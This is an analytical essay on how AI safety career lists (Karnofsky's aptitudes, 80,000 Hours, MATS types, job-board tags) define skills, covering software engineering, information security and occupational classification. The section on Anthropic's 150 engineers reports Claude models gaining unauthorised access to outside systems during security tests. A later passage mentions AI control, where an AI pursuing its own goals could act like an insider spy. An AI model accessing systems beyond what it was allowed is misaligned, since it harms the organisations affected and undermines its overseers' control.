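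A posting describes a job, not the past career of the person who gets it. In her review, Zurek guesses that a significant share of the people running AI safety nonprofits are or used to be researchers. She doubts this is ideal, since great researchers aren't especially likely to be good at management or strategy. She also thinks the field gives leaders too little extra pay and status to make up for the risk and responsibility, so people who could lead may prefer to stay in research.

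This argument is sensible, but the postings don't support it much. An organisation has to choose among the people who apply. For senior operations jobs, Zurek reports anecdotally that employers mostly find either juniors who share their aims or experienced people who don't. If the same is true of leadership jobs, a researcher who manages fairly well may still be the best candidate. Zurek found no systematic data on whether the field has too few leaders. She points out that a shortage could be hard to see, because when an organisation can't find a new head, one of its researchers may take over out of duty.

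A survey gives some support to the idea that employers need leaders with other skills. For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), Barnes and Todd surveyed 38 people who ran organisations in the field. These organisations had trouble finding people with policy experience and good chiefs of staff, whose work mostly takes organisation-building skills. They also struggled to find Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes also runs the job board, so the survey isn't a fully independent check. It also didn't cover whether researchers make poor leaders.

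A better test would be to look up who got the 349 jobs, note which of them had been researchers, and compare how their organisations did over the next few years. Until someone does that, the postings support only the more modest advice that someone who wants to run an AI safety organisation should learn management along with operations, strategy or policy, whether or not she starts as a researcher.

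### Jobs the data miss or count twice

Zurek notes that the board misses jobs that organisations fill in closed hiring rounds or advertise only elsewhere. She expects this to affect senior and leadership jobs most, which is another reason to be careful with the figure of 349.

She also relied on 80,000 Hours to decide which jobs were worth including. 80,000 Hours says that it probably lists too few jobs outside Britain and America, at new organisations it hasn't heard of, and at large organisations with more vacancies than its staff can review. It tells readers to treat a job's absence from the board as a neutral signal. The board also includes some jobs mainly for what people can learn in them. Barnes gives the example of getting AI security experience at a cybersecurity organisation. A few of the 683 information security postings may therefore be listed for the experience they offer rather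 than for work on AI safety itself.

Zurek couldn't tell how often an employer had posted the same job twice or used one advert to hire several people. She also left in general calls for expressions of interest, and possibly some volunteer positions. She thinks this probably didn't change the results much. That seems right for large gaps, such as the one between research and outreach. But software engineering, operations and information security are within 75 postings of one another, so a few dozen repeats could change their order.

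Changes over time are even harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours noticed that policy postings rose after mid-2023, around the time it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. The tag counts can't show whether employers wanted more policy staff or 80,000 Hours looked harder for policy jobs.

Zurek has said she would love to repeat the analysis in a year, but she would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change in July 2026. If its staff now spend more time looking for AI jobs, AI postings on the board could rise even if employers aren't hiring more people.

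## Software engineering and information security since 2021

Zurek's tag counts pool three years of adverts, so they can't show whether a category that made sense in 2023 still did in 2026. The two technical entries on Karnofsky's 2021 list, software engineering and information security, are a better test of how long a category lasts, because he gave specific reasons for recommending them and both fields have changed a great deal since.

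### Karnofsky's case for software engineers

Karnofsky thought AI companies wanted software engineers and might soon want more. Some engineers worked directly on safety research. Others built large AI systems, and he thought this work could also do some good if the company put reducing risk first, released its systems cautiously and used them for safety research. Political organisations that analyse a lot of data also needed programmers, and he expected that groups working on pandemics would eventually need them too. The work also paid well, especially for people who joined a successful start-up early, so an engineer who never found a longtermist job could still donate.

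He suggested that beginners start with a coding school such as App Academy or Lambda School. He thought someone would probably have to be among the top few percent of students at such a school to get a job at DeepMind or OpenAI.

This was reasonable advice in 2021. About six years earlier, 80,000 Hours had told many readers to learn to code, and it now says this worked out well for those who did. The number of software developers in America rose from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024. A reader who enrolled in a coding school in the summer of 2021 and found a job within a year would have had more than two years' experience by February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its AI coding tool.

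### Who writes the code now

Karnofsky had named Anthropic as one of the companies where engineers could work on safety. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May, up from the low single digits before the release of Claude Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an engineer at the company who hadn't written any code in five months.

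The figure of more than 80% doesn't show whether Anthropic's engineers write less code themselves than they used to. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%, or 1.6 times as much as they merged in 2024 (8 × 0.2). People would be writing less than in 2024 only if Claude's share were above 87.5%.

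The amount of code that each engineer has to answer for has clearly grown. HotHardware describes Anthropic's engineers as directing and reviewing the work while Claude writes much of the code. If they checked every line as carefully as they did in 2024, they would have eight times as much to read.

Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, since a longer program isn't necessarily better. The company also sells Claude Code, and its staff probably adopted it sooner than programmers at a bank or a hospital. Its figures are a better guide to jobs at AI companies, where Karnofsky hoped some of his readers would work, than to software jobs in general.

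In the wider job market, 80,000 Hours sees signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior engineers, while senior employment and average wages have gone up. It gives no figures, and junior hiring could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. But employers also told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, which fits the pattern. 80,000 Hours now says that whether to learn to code is "much more ambiguous" than it was ten years ago.

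Other parts of the 80,000 Hours website are more encouraging. The skills list, last updated in August 2025, tells readers to learn to code, and *Software and tech skills* recommends coding bootcamps. That profile says 80,000 Hours has advised many people who got junior engineering jobs in less than a year by attending one. According to the 80,000 Hours archive, the profile was last updated in December 2023, so these people presumably found their jobs when employers had more work for beginners. The profile does suggest learning to use AI coding tools, and says it is reasonably likely that many future software jobs will depend heavily on them.

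The profile's tests of whether a beginner is on track have also become less reliable. Students are supposed to check whether they succeed at their assigned projects and progress faster than their classmates. A student whose AI model does the assignments could pass both tests without learning to program. Other signs in the profile are harder to fake, such as colleagues bringing her their problems or people managing to use what she built without her help, but she can observe these only once somebody has hired her.

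### Whether software engineering is still one ability

The category was always broad. 80,000 Hours informally defines software and tech skills as "being good at computers", and includes machine learning, data science and information security. Karnofsky's entry was narrower, but even an ordinary software engineer has to decide what a program should do, write it, and judge whether it works and will keep working.

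In 2021 it made sense to treat software engineering as one ability, because people learned to judge code by writing a lot of it, and employers paid them while they learned. AI now writes much of the code. Anthropic contrasts tasks such as working out why a network slows down under heavy load with the work of its most senior people, who decide which problems are worth working on.

The skills that 80,000 Hours lists for directing AI include writing clear specifications, designing around the weaknesses of different models, setting up checks for errors and understanding what users really want. It says these are similar to the skills of managing people, and that there is already evidence that competent managers of people are also better at managing teams of AI agents.

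The graduate at the logistics company could probably do some of this without technical training. She knows how the depot works, so she could describe a scheduling tool clearly enough for an AI model to write it. But unlike an experienced engineer, she might not know to check whether the tool exposes customers' addresses or will crash on the busiest day of the year.

Software engineering now covers at least two abilities that people can have separately. One is working out what software should do and getting AI to produce it, which organisation builders may already be good at. The other is judging the result, which still takes technical knowledge. People may keep writing code mainly to learn how to judge it.

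This makes software engineering a worse fit for Karnofsky's list, which favoured abilities that ordinary employers will pay beginners to practise. In 2021 it met this condition about as well as anything on the list, because so many companies would pay beginners to write simple programs. Employers will still pay someone with five years' experience to practise. In machine learning, for example, 80,000 Hours argues that automation is raising the value of the work only people can do, and cites rapidly rising salaries. Beginners may have to practise some other way.

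### The 2019 argument for information security

Karnofsky took much of his case for information security from two of his staff at Open Philanthropy. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) argued that some people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs), such as engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI, should train in security.

They expected states and other capable attackers to try to steal the work of leading AI projects. A theft could put advanced AI in the hands of someone malicious or careless. It could also make a race between projects more dangerous. A project with a comfortable lead has time for safety checks, but its leaders will be less willing to do them if they think a rival may steal the technology in the meantime.

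Security experts could also contribute to research. New cryptographic methods might let rival AI projects prove to one another that they are keeping an agreement, for example about how they use their computers, without revealing everything else. In biosecurity, a researcher who looks for weaknesses in a country's defences so that someone can fix them also produces a list that a terrorist could use.

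Zabel and Muehlhauser knew from experience that hiring for this work was hard. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. Talented candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere and manage large teams. The job was also unusual because it involved helping both Open Philanthropy and several organisations it funded, each with different needs. Open Philanthropy had to choose especially carefully, since these organisations might feel unable to refuse help from someone their funder had hired.

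The post's solution was for people who already cared about catastrophic risks to learn security, ideally on a top team at a company like Google. If no suitable job came up, they would still have a well-paid profession. One reader applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google because of the post.

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risks in 2019. They thought the number would probably exceed 25 within ten years, and that more than 75 was at least "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

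Two years later, Karnofsky broadly agreed with them and quoted their forecast. But he wrote that, as far as he knew, there weren't many effective altruists with advanced careers in information security, and it was the only aptitude on his list for which he gave no examples. He recommended it because of an argument about what AI projects would need, whereas he based most of his other entries on people whose careers had gone well.

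Interest in information security grew over the next two years. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (May 2022), Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim urged effective altruists to give security a higher priority. Ladish had commented on a draft of the 2019 post and by then worked on Anthropic's security team. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added the field to its priority paths (*Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*).

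### Checking the forecast

The forecast seems to have come true years early. By a quick count, 683 postings in Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) have the information security tag, including 314 from six AI companies.

Zabel and Muehlhauser meant something narrower than any job that requires security skills. One reader of their post had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. The reply was that the key roles were closer to a "security officer", who would work out how a state might attack a particular organisation, design partly custom defences and train the staff to use them. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who hadn't met its needs.

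The tag doesn't make that distinction. The 80,000 Hours job board lists security roles alongside safety ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and even there, some of the security roles may be close to what any large software company needs. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* warns that many positions in the field involve conventional cybersecurity work, which it considers useful but doesn't focus on.

Zabel and Muehlhauser were forecasting how many experts employers would want at any one time. A count of adverts over three years, which may include repeats, also doesn't measure that.

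Even so, employers have probably passed the lower figure. They have if just 26 of the 683 postings, or about 4%, represent separate roles of the right kind that still exist. Passing 75 would take about 11%, which also seems quite possible. The forecast also included biosecurity, while Zurek's data cover only AI. Reading a hundred of the adverts and counting how many involve defending AI models against states would give a much better estimate. The ten years don't end until June 2029, so a low count now wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

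### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Companies meet some of their demand for security staff by moving existing employees, so it never appears on job boards. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic set out its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams.

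Reports differ on how to interpret the move. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the engineers are on secondment, with security as their main focus. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* says the company temporarily redirected them during an earlier security push. If that is right, the move wasn't simply a response to the incidents, and many of the engineers may return to building products.

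In either case, one company found 150 people for this work, twice the number of roles that Zabel and Muehlhauser had considered plausible for the whole field. But product engineers temporarily assigned to several teams are very different from the security officers Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped to find. The move suggests that a company in a hurry can use general software engineers for a good deal of security and related work.

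Anthropic's other measures show how hard it is to say which security jobs are about catastrophic risk. eSecurity Planet reports that the company cut back standing access to systems containing customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and monitored more of what happens on its systems. Limiting access this way makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model and for a careless employee to leak a customer's files. Zabel and Muehlhauser would presumably count an engineer's job doing this as work on catastrophic risk because it helps prevent model theft, even if she took the job to protect customer data.

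### Where 80,000 Hours puts security now

80,000 Hours has not classified information security consistently. In early 2025, it listed information security and programming as separate key skills. Its skills list has no entry for information security, and its software profile treats the field as one of several ways to specialise. Its career guide lists it as a separate specialist skill. The AI security profile, which describes a career path, gives the most detailed advice.

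The new profile describes a broader path than the one Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended. They worried mainly about human attackers. The profile also covers AI control, partly as a security problem, because an AI system that pursues its own goals might behave like a spy inside the company. It includes verification too, which means checking that companies and governments keep to rules and agreements about AI. Zabel and Muehlhauser had mentioned this only as a possible research topic.

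80,000 Hours recommends the path mainly to people who already have security experience, since most people find it much easier to learn enough about AI than to become good at security. This is nearly the reverse of the 2019 plan, in which people who already worried about AI would learn security. One commenter at the time suspected that training makes fewer people good at security than at machine learning, and proposed that effective altruists also try to interest experienced security staff in catastrophic risks.

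Karnofsky's advice to beginners is still good. Someone who took an ordinary security job at a large technology company in 2021 would now have five years of the experience that 80,000 Hours says AI safety lacks. In its profile, 80,000 Hours also says that AI security involves similar methods and a similar mindset to other security work, and that experienced people can start applying immediately.

For a newcomer in 2026, the profile instead suggests quickly mastering one subfield, such as a particular way of verifying hardware, or joining a technical fellowship like MATS. That is closer to choosing a path than to building a broad aptitude, and it is riskier because employers might turn out to need something else.

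*We need non cybersecurity people too*, written by someone who mentors effective altruists on IT careers, argues that the field shouldn't aim for an oversupply of cybersecurity professionals. As interest in cybersecurity grew, more people had asked the mentor how to move into it. The mentor thinks specialists in infrastructure and other technology can help with AI risk, and even improve security, without changing fields. Anthropic's use of product engineers gives this view some support.

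### Why one entry lasted better

Software engineering has stayed on the lists, but the advice on how to start has become outdated because it assumed that employers would keep paying beginners to write simple code. The advice to get a security job at almost any company was still useful five years later, although information security had moved from one heading to another.

Security could face the same difficulty. According to 80,000 Hours, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the whole previous year. If junior staff learn partly by finding such bugs, AI may soon take over some of their practice too. More capable AI also gives companies more to defend and makes attackers more dangerous, so demand for security experts could keep growing while it becomes harder to train as one.

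An adviser can therefore be right about which abilities will matter and still send beginners to the wrong first job. Karnofsky made his list more useful by including first steps for each aptitude and ways to tell whether one is on track, but those are also the parts that need revising most often.

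## How the lists were derived and where their categories overlap

Information security has its own entry on Karnofsky's list and its own tag on the job board, but 80,000 Hours' skills page includes it under software and tech. These differences come partly from how each author drew up the categories and partly from what they wanted readers to do with them.

### Judgement, interviews and tags

Advisers are good at noticing things that take years to show. Karnofsky could see that people who learned to manage at ordinary companies sometimes became important to AI organisations much later, which an employer talking about this year's hiring would be unlikely to mention. But he knew some kinds of work much better than others. He wrote more about research than anything else on his list because, by his own account, he knew it fairly well. A funder who had spent ten years in computer security might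 have divided security into three entries and said less about research.

Interviews can reveal the reasons for a preference. For example, employers told MATS Research that research vision and willingness to compromise tended not to go together. A count of tags can't show this, because tags record only what employers want, not whom they can find.

Interviews depend on employers knowing what they need. In a comment on *AI safety is maturing*, one reader argued that organisations in the field can't define their needs, so they write the wrong requirements into job descriptions and screen candidates badly. The commenter also complained that the field keeps surveying itself instead of asking established industries how they solved their hiring problems. If this is right, the job-board data have the same weakness, because 80,000 Hours bases its tags on the same job descriptions.

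The tags are crude, but they cover thousands of jobs at hundreds of employers, enough to count fairly unusual combinations of skills. They don't record how good someone has to be at each skill. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* pulls vacancies directly from employers' own hiring systems, so no curator decides which ones to include. Only 11 of its 69 jobs state a minimum number of years' experience, and the median among those is four years. Although the sample is small and leaves out employers whose systems aren't open in this way, a beginner may learn more from that figure than from the tag "research".

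None of the list-makers tested people's abilities or systematically watched them work. Researchers who study occupations have done both.

### From test scores to aptitudes

The US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to help match people with occupations. According to EBSCO's *General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB)*, it has twelve timed subtests, some done on paper and others by handling objects. They measure nine aptitudes: intelligence, verbal aptitude, numerical aptitude, spatial aptitude, form perception, clerical perception, motor coordination, finger dexterity and manual dexterity.

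Psychologists derive categories like these by factor analysis. They give the same people many tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They then look for a smaller number of underlying factors that would explain the correlations.

Suppose vocabulary scores have a correlation of 0.72 with reading scores and 0.63 with synonym scores, and reading and synonym scores have a correlation of 0.56 with each other. A single factor could explain all three correlations if the tests' correlations with that factor, called loadings, were 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for reading and 0.7 for synonyms. Multiplying the loadings for each pair gives the original correlations (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). If scores on a fourth test, putting pegs in a board, barely correlated with the other three,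 the psychologists would need something else to explain them. With a few more tests of handling objects, they might find a second factor. They would then name the factors, perhaps "verbal aptitude" and "manual dexterity", and keep the tests that measure each one best.

The psychologists still have to use their judgement to choose the tests, the number of factors and the names, and they can't discover an ability that none of their tests requires. The resulting categories can also overlap. The GATB's intelligence score combines three subtests, each of which also counts towards another of the battery's nine aptitudes. Vocabulary is the whole measure of verbal aptitude, three-dimensional space is the whole measure of spatial aptitude, and arithmetic reasoning is part of the measure of numerical aptitude.

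Factor analysis shows which abilities go together, but not whether they matter in a particular job. To find that out, researchers compare test scores with how well people later perform at work. A committee examined this question for the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (Hartigan and Wigdor, eds., 1989). Employers wanted to use the battery for many jobs where nobody had studied it, so the committee had to predict how well it would work in those jobs from its record in others. The report's chapter *GATB Validities* (National Academies) describes two main steps, which were compiling the existing data on how well scores predicted performance and then estimating the true relationship by correcting for weaknesses in the research, such as small samples.

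Karnofsky's approach depends on a similar prediction, that someone who manages projects well in an ordinary company will later do well in an AI job that doesn't exist yet. To test this with the committee's method, researchers could follow people who moved into AI safety from other industries and compare their old performance reviews with their new ones. A strong correlation for managers and a weak one for communicators would suggest that management transfers better. No list can currently show whether it does.

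Factor analysis could also help settle where information security belongs. Researchers might ask a few hundred people to fix a bug, find the flaw in a company's access rules, write a briefing for a minister and plan a conference, among other tasks. If the people who were good at fixing bugs were also good at finding security flaws, that would be some reason to combine software engineering and information security. But software engineers may have learned both skills in the same job, so the correlation could reflect shared training rather than a single ability. A one-day test would also measure research taste and the ability to manage people poorly, because both take months to show.

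### Rating jobs in O*NET

The American government also used the GATB's nine aptitudes to describe jobs. According to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), trained analysts visited workplaces to interview and observe workers for the 1991 edition of its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They rated the level of each aptitude required for each of the dictionary's more than 12,000 job titles.

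In the late 1990s, the government developed an electronic replacement called O*NET. Its designers first chose to describe occupations, which are broader than jobs. "Commercial aircraft pilot", for example, covers pilots at different airlines who fly different planes. Separate teams then drew up a list of descriptors for each kind of information about an occupation, including the four kinds most relevant here.

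Abilities are relatively lasting traits. O*NET's *Content Model Reference* currently defines them as "natural talents and capabilities that affect how well someone can perform work". The O*NET team took its 52 abilities from an earlier classification based on a large body of research, and arranged them in 15 groups within four broader ones.

Knowledge means organised facts and principles about a subject. The team began with 49 knowledge descriptors, compared them with other classifications, and settled on 33 after many rounds of expert judgement.

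Skills come from experience and practice. *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* describes them as developed capacities that help people learn or acquire knowledge more quickly. They include social, technical and resource management skills.

Work activities are kinds of behaviour that appear in many different tasks. The National Research Council gives the example of throwing a ball, which would be an activity in sport because it is part of many tasks in different games. The team identified 42 such activities, and the current version keeps 41 of them.

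The last step is to rate each occupation. O*NET collects data on 239 descriptors using 400 scales, because many descriptors have more than one. For example, the activity of monitoring and controlling resources is rated from 1 to 5 for its importance in the occupation and from 1 to 7 for the level required. Trained analysts rate the abilities and skills after reviewing up-to-date information about the occupation, including its tasks. Surveys of workers and occupational experts also help keep the database current. The resulting profiles let someone compare a hospital manager with a warehouse manager without first deciding whether they do the same kind of work.

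Job-board tags are a rough version of the importance scale. They mark a job's one to three most important skills but, unlike the level scale, don't show how much skill the job requires. Programming may be equally important to an engineer at a large AI company and to the only programmer at a small think tank, but the company will probably require a much higher level.

The database isn't purely scientific either. Although it was a large government project with specialist teams, it had some of the same problems as Karnofsky's blog post. The National Research Council found that the original team had never clearly defined "skill" and hadn't always explained why it included some skills and left out others. The team had treated stages of problem solving, such as gathering information and generating ideas, as separate skills, despite considerable evidence that experts don't solve messy problems in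 stages. The current version has dropped these skills. The council also questioned why "repairing and maintaining mechanical equipment" was an activity rather than a task or a skill. Some of the knowledge categories, such as "psychology", may be too general to be informative, and much of what plumbers and pilots need to know seems to be missing.

None of the AI safety list-makers reports testing its categories with factor analysis or ratings like these, and such a study may not exist. MATS Research hasn't even expressly assessed the predictions in its 2024 study, and checking whether Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers are three distinct types would take a separate test.

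A modest test of the categories wouldn't be hard to run. Two people could independently read 200 job descriptions and rate how important each of a dozen abilities is to the job and what level the job requires. If they often disagreed, the categories would be too vague. Otherwise, researchers could check which abilities employers want together. The results would show how well the categories describe jobs, but not whether the same person can be good at everything in a category.

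### The lists side by side

The table matches Karnofsky's nine entries with the closest categories on the other lists, then adds the two entries that only 80,000 Hours has. Most of the matches are approximate. One comes from 80,000 Hours itself, which tells organisation builders to filter the job board by "management" and "operations".

| Karnofsky, 2021 | 80,000 Hours, August 2026 | MATS type | Job-board tags |
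|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation building | Organisation-building | Amplifier, with enough technical knowledge | Operations, management, strategy, finance, legal |
| Political and bureaucratic | Policy and political skills | Amplifier, loosely | Policy |
| Research on longtermist topics | Research | Connector, if the work is technical | Research, policy |
| Communicator | Communicating ideas | Amplifier, in part | Outreach |
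| Entrepreneur | Organisation-building | None, though founders are often Connectors | Management, strategy |
| Community building | Organisation-building and communicating ideas | Amplifier | Outreach, operations, management |
| Software engineering | Software and tech | Iterator, if the work involves experiments | Software engineering, data |
| Information security | Software and tech | None | Information security |
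| Academia | Research, expertise in a top problem | Connector or Iterator | Research |
| No entry | Experience with an emerging power | None | Usually policy or research |
| No entry | Expertise in a top problem | None | Depends on the subject |

MATS's Amplifier type covers parts of four of Karnofsky's entries, but MATS divides technical research more finely than he does. These differences fit each list's purpose. A research programme needs to know whether an applicant can run experiments or lead a team, but has much less reason to separate fundraisers from conference organisers. Karnofsky was writing for people who might do any of these things.

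### When one category contains another

80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* lists fifteen skills, including running operations, managing people, accounting and nonprofit law. The list mostly repeats Karnofsky's twelve specialisms. 80,000 Hours split operations from project management, split fundraising from marketing, and added entrepreneurship, which Karnofsky had listed as a separate aptitude.

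Moving entrepreneurship makes limited difference, because 80,000 Hours still gives founders separate advice. It suggests that someone is probably on track if a top incubator accepts her after six months to a year of work. If she can't get into one, it suggests she should consider learning to build organisations some other way, or trying a completely different skill set. Karnofsky's test takes longer, since he looks at how the organisation is doing over its first couple of years. Both say a would-be founder needs an idea she is really excited about, and neither treats being good at running an office as a reason to start a company.

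The size of a category has a bigger effect on figures for demand. Policy is the second most common tag on the job board after research, with 890 postings (24%), but combining the tags to match 80,000 Hours' skill sets moves it to fourth. Software engineering, information security or both appear on 1,210 postings (758 + 683 − 231), or 33%. Operations, management or both appear on 1,061 (702 + 512 − 153), or 29%, even before adding strategy, finance and legal jobs.

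Legal work also shows that a category can make sense in general but fit AI safety poorly. 80,000 Hours lists corporate and nonprofit law under organisation building, alongside finance. In Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, 27 of the 43 finance postings also have the operations tag, as this grouping would predict. But 27 of the 44 legal postings have the policy tag, and 25 have the research tag. Many of these legal jobs probably involve studying or shaping rules for AI rather than handling the employer's own legal matters. A law student who read only the organisation-building page might prepare for the wrong kind of legal job.

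A broad category can also hide differences in what employers require. A career review published by 80,000 Hours in 2026 covers the jobs that help AI safety organisations grow: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads, and programme or research managers. These would all normally count as organisation building, but the review says that hiring managers often want people who know a lot about AI safety as well as how to run things. Experienced professionals sometimes apply for jobs that fit their backgrounds and are rejected early because they haven't shown that they understand the organisation's priorities. One expert would prefer a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy to one with several more years of management experience.

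According to the review, narrowly defined work, such as setting up a personnel or computer system, requires less knowledge of AI. This helps to reconcile the review with the 2024 MATS study, which found that organisations often hired Amplifiers who knew little about the field. A recruiter who only schedules interviews can learn about AI safety on the job, but a recruiting lead who judges whether a candidate's views fit the organisation's mission needs to know much more from the start.

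### When the difference is the purpose

Karnofsky separated organisation building from political work mainly by purpose: the first serves an institution's existing goals, and the second tries to change them.

The two can look identical from outside. According to 80,000 Hours, some chiefs of staff attend most of their chief executive's meetings and handle the executive's inbox. One chief of staff at an AI company may do this to help her boss carry out his plans faster, while another may do it in the hope of persuading her boss to delay releasing a dangerous model. An analyst who watched both for a day might give them the same ratings. The same person might also have the first aim one day and the second the next.

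The distinction matters because Karnofsky advises new organisation builders to join almost any small, growing company, but tells people interested in political work to choose their institution first. A graduate who hopes to change how governments handle AI could waste several years following the advice for organisation builders, even if she became an excellent manager.

Purpose is a poor basis for a job-board category, though, because a curator can tell from a listing that a job involves managing a budget, but not what the person hired will try to change.

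### Abilities, subjects and careers on one list

O*NET's designers tried to keep knowledge separate from skills and activities so that a single job could have all three. The AI safety lists mostly mix them. Karnofsky's list has organisation building, a set of skills and activities, alongside academia, a career. The 80,000 Hours list has communication alongside knowledge of an emerging power.

Overlap between categories does little harm on a job board, where a posting can have several tags. It matters more when an adviser tells readers to choose one entry. An economics lecturer who knows a lot about China and writes well for the public could belong to three of Karnofsky's entries and four of 80,000 Hours', but the decision she faces might be whether to spend the next year writing journal articles or a popular book.

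Karnofsky noticed some of this overlap. He wrote that an academic might do the same research as someone under his research heading, and that raising the profile of longtermist ideas within a field was a kind of specialised communication. He didn't mention that corporate communications appears twice on his list, as a specialism within organisation building and as a good way to start as a communicator.

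Community building overlaps even more with related categories. The organiser of a university AI safety group books rooms, runs events and recruits members, much as an organisation builder would, and also explains ideas to newcomers and recommends reading, much as a communicator would. Karnofsky still gave community building its own entry, but the 80,000 Hours skills page has no entry for it.

A group organiser could get most of her practical advice from the organisation-building and communication categories, but they would give her the wrong measures of success. She may have no boss to promote her, so the usual signs of success for an organisation builder don't help. If she judged herself as a communicator, she might count followers and be pleased with a mailing list of 2,000 people. Karnofsky's test for organisers depends on regular attendance and a few highly promising members, which a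 group with that mailing list could easily lack. Almost every task in the organiser category also belongs to another category, so the separate category is useful mainly for its test.

### Three jobs on every list

On Karnofsky's list, the job of research manager at a fellowship most obviously belongs under organisation building, which includes managing people and projects. It could also come under community building, since fellowships introduce researchers to the field and to one another. 80,000 Hours would count it as organisation building, and the 2026 career review covers it by name. For MATS, it is a typical Amplifier job. On the job board, it would probably have the management and research tags.

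The lists agree that the job is about helping other people work, but they suggest different ways to prepare for it. A beginner following the general advice on organisation building could learn to manage at almost any well-run company. MATS says that a research manager needs relevant knowledge and research experience to give useful feedback, and that being friendly and supportive isn't enough. Its managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. Of the three who described their careers, Daniel Filan had studied for a doctorate in AI, Jeffrey Heninger had worked in plasma physics, and Avery Griffin had taken part in MATS as a researcher. The 80,000 Hours review is slightly less demanding, saying that research managers typically need some knowledge of the research, but less than the researchers have.

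This would change the advice for the graduate at the logistics company. If she wants to manage AI researchers, she should probably do some research herself first, even if she never becomes very good at it. She might have a better chance as a programme manager, who designs and runs fellowships, workshops or events, often with help from experts. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer candidates were interested. The review puts programme and research managers under the same heading, but her experience would prepare her much better for managing programmes than for managing research.

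An engineer who tests models at a government institute would come under software engineering in Karnofsky's list and software and tech in the 80,000 Hours list. MATS would probably call this engineer an Iterator. A co-author of its 2024 study guessed that MATS participants who had worked on testing models could become strong research engineers.

The job board would probably also tag this job as research. At the UK AI Security Institute, 45 of the 71 software engineering postings (63%) also have the research tag, compared with 48% across the whole board. The tag is useful, but it could mislead someone who then turned to Karnofsky's advice on research, which covers choosing a big question, forming your own view and publishing the reasoning. She would learn more about this job by building a test for a model and finding out why it gives unreliable results.

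Working for a government doesn't make her job political in Karnofsky's sense. She might never try to influence a minister, and her manager may judge her mostly on whether the tests work. Most of the lists therefore imply that she should first become a good programmer. MATS would add that she should get plenty of practice running experiments. She would need to think about political skill only if she hoped to move from testing models to deciding what the government does with the results.

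**A policy communications lead at a nonprofit** is the hardest to place. Karnofsky counts think tank staff who present ideas to policymakers as communicators, but he lists public relations under organisation building. 80,000 Hours also lists communications and public relations as organisation-building skills, but notes that people in these jobs benefit from a separate skill set, communicating ideas. She would also need some of the policy and political skills that 80,000 Hours describes. Under the MATS update, she would loosely count as an Amplifier. The job board would probably tag her job "policy" and "outreach", and perhaps "management" if she runs a team.

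A beginner who wanted this job could reasonably become a journalist, a press officer at an ordinary company or a junior policy adviser, depending on which category she read about. These jobs would teach her quite different things. A journalist learns to make a complicated subject interesting to the public, a press officer learns to protect an organisation's reputation and get several people to approve a statement quickly, and a policy adviser learns what officials can do and when they are likely to listen.

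She should probably choose based on whom the nonprofit wants to persuade. If it mainly writes for officials and their advisers, direct policy experience would be especially useful. Employers who answered 80,000 Hours' hiring survey thought one to three years of it was plenty to start contributing to AI policy, and that it could include reading widely, building relationships, learning how legislation works and responding to public consultations. If the nonprofit mostly wants newspapers to cover its research, she would be better off spending those years as a journalist.

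## Kinds of work the lists leave out

None of the lists has a category for a professional mediator, whereas the policy communications lead could come under several categories on every list. Readers began pointing out gaps like this in the comments on Karnofsky's 2021 post.

### Additions that readers proposed

One commenter suggested an aptitude for negotiation and handling conflicting interests. It would include knowing what you want from a dispute, working out what other people want even when they can't put it into words, and finding settlements that nobody had considered. The commenter's examples ranged from politicians who win votes from both parties to lawyers who handle mergers.

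They explained the gap with a thought experiment. In 2050, a company run by longtermists makes a breakthrough and thinks it could build an AI system that transforms the world with 10 to 100 times its current resources. It has to decide whether and how to tell its investors, the American and Chinese governments, and the big technology companies. Karnofsky's aptitudes cover nearly all the work that got the company this far. An entrepreneur founded it, organisation builders run it, engineers built its software, and security staff stop rivals from stealing its research or listening in on the talks. But none of the aptitudes focuses on reaching a deal between parties who want different things.

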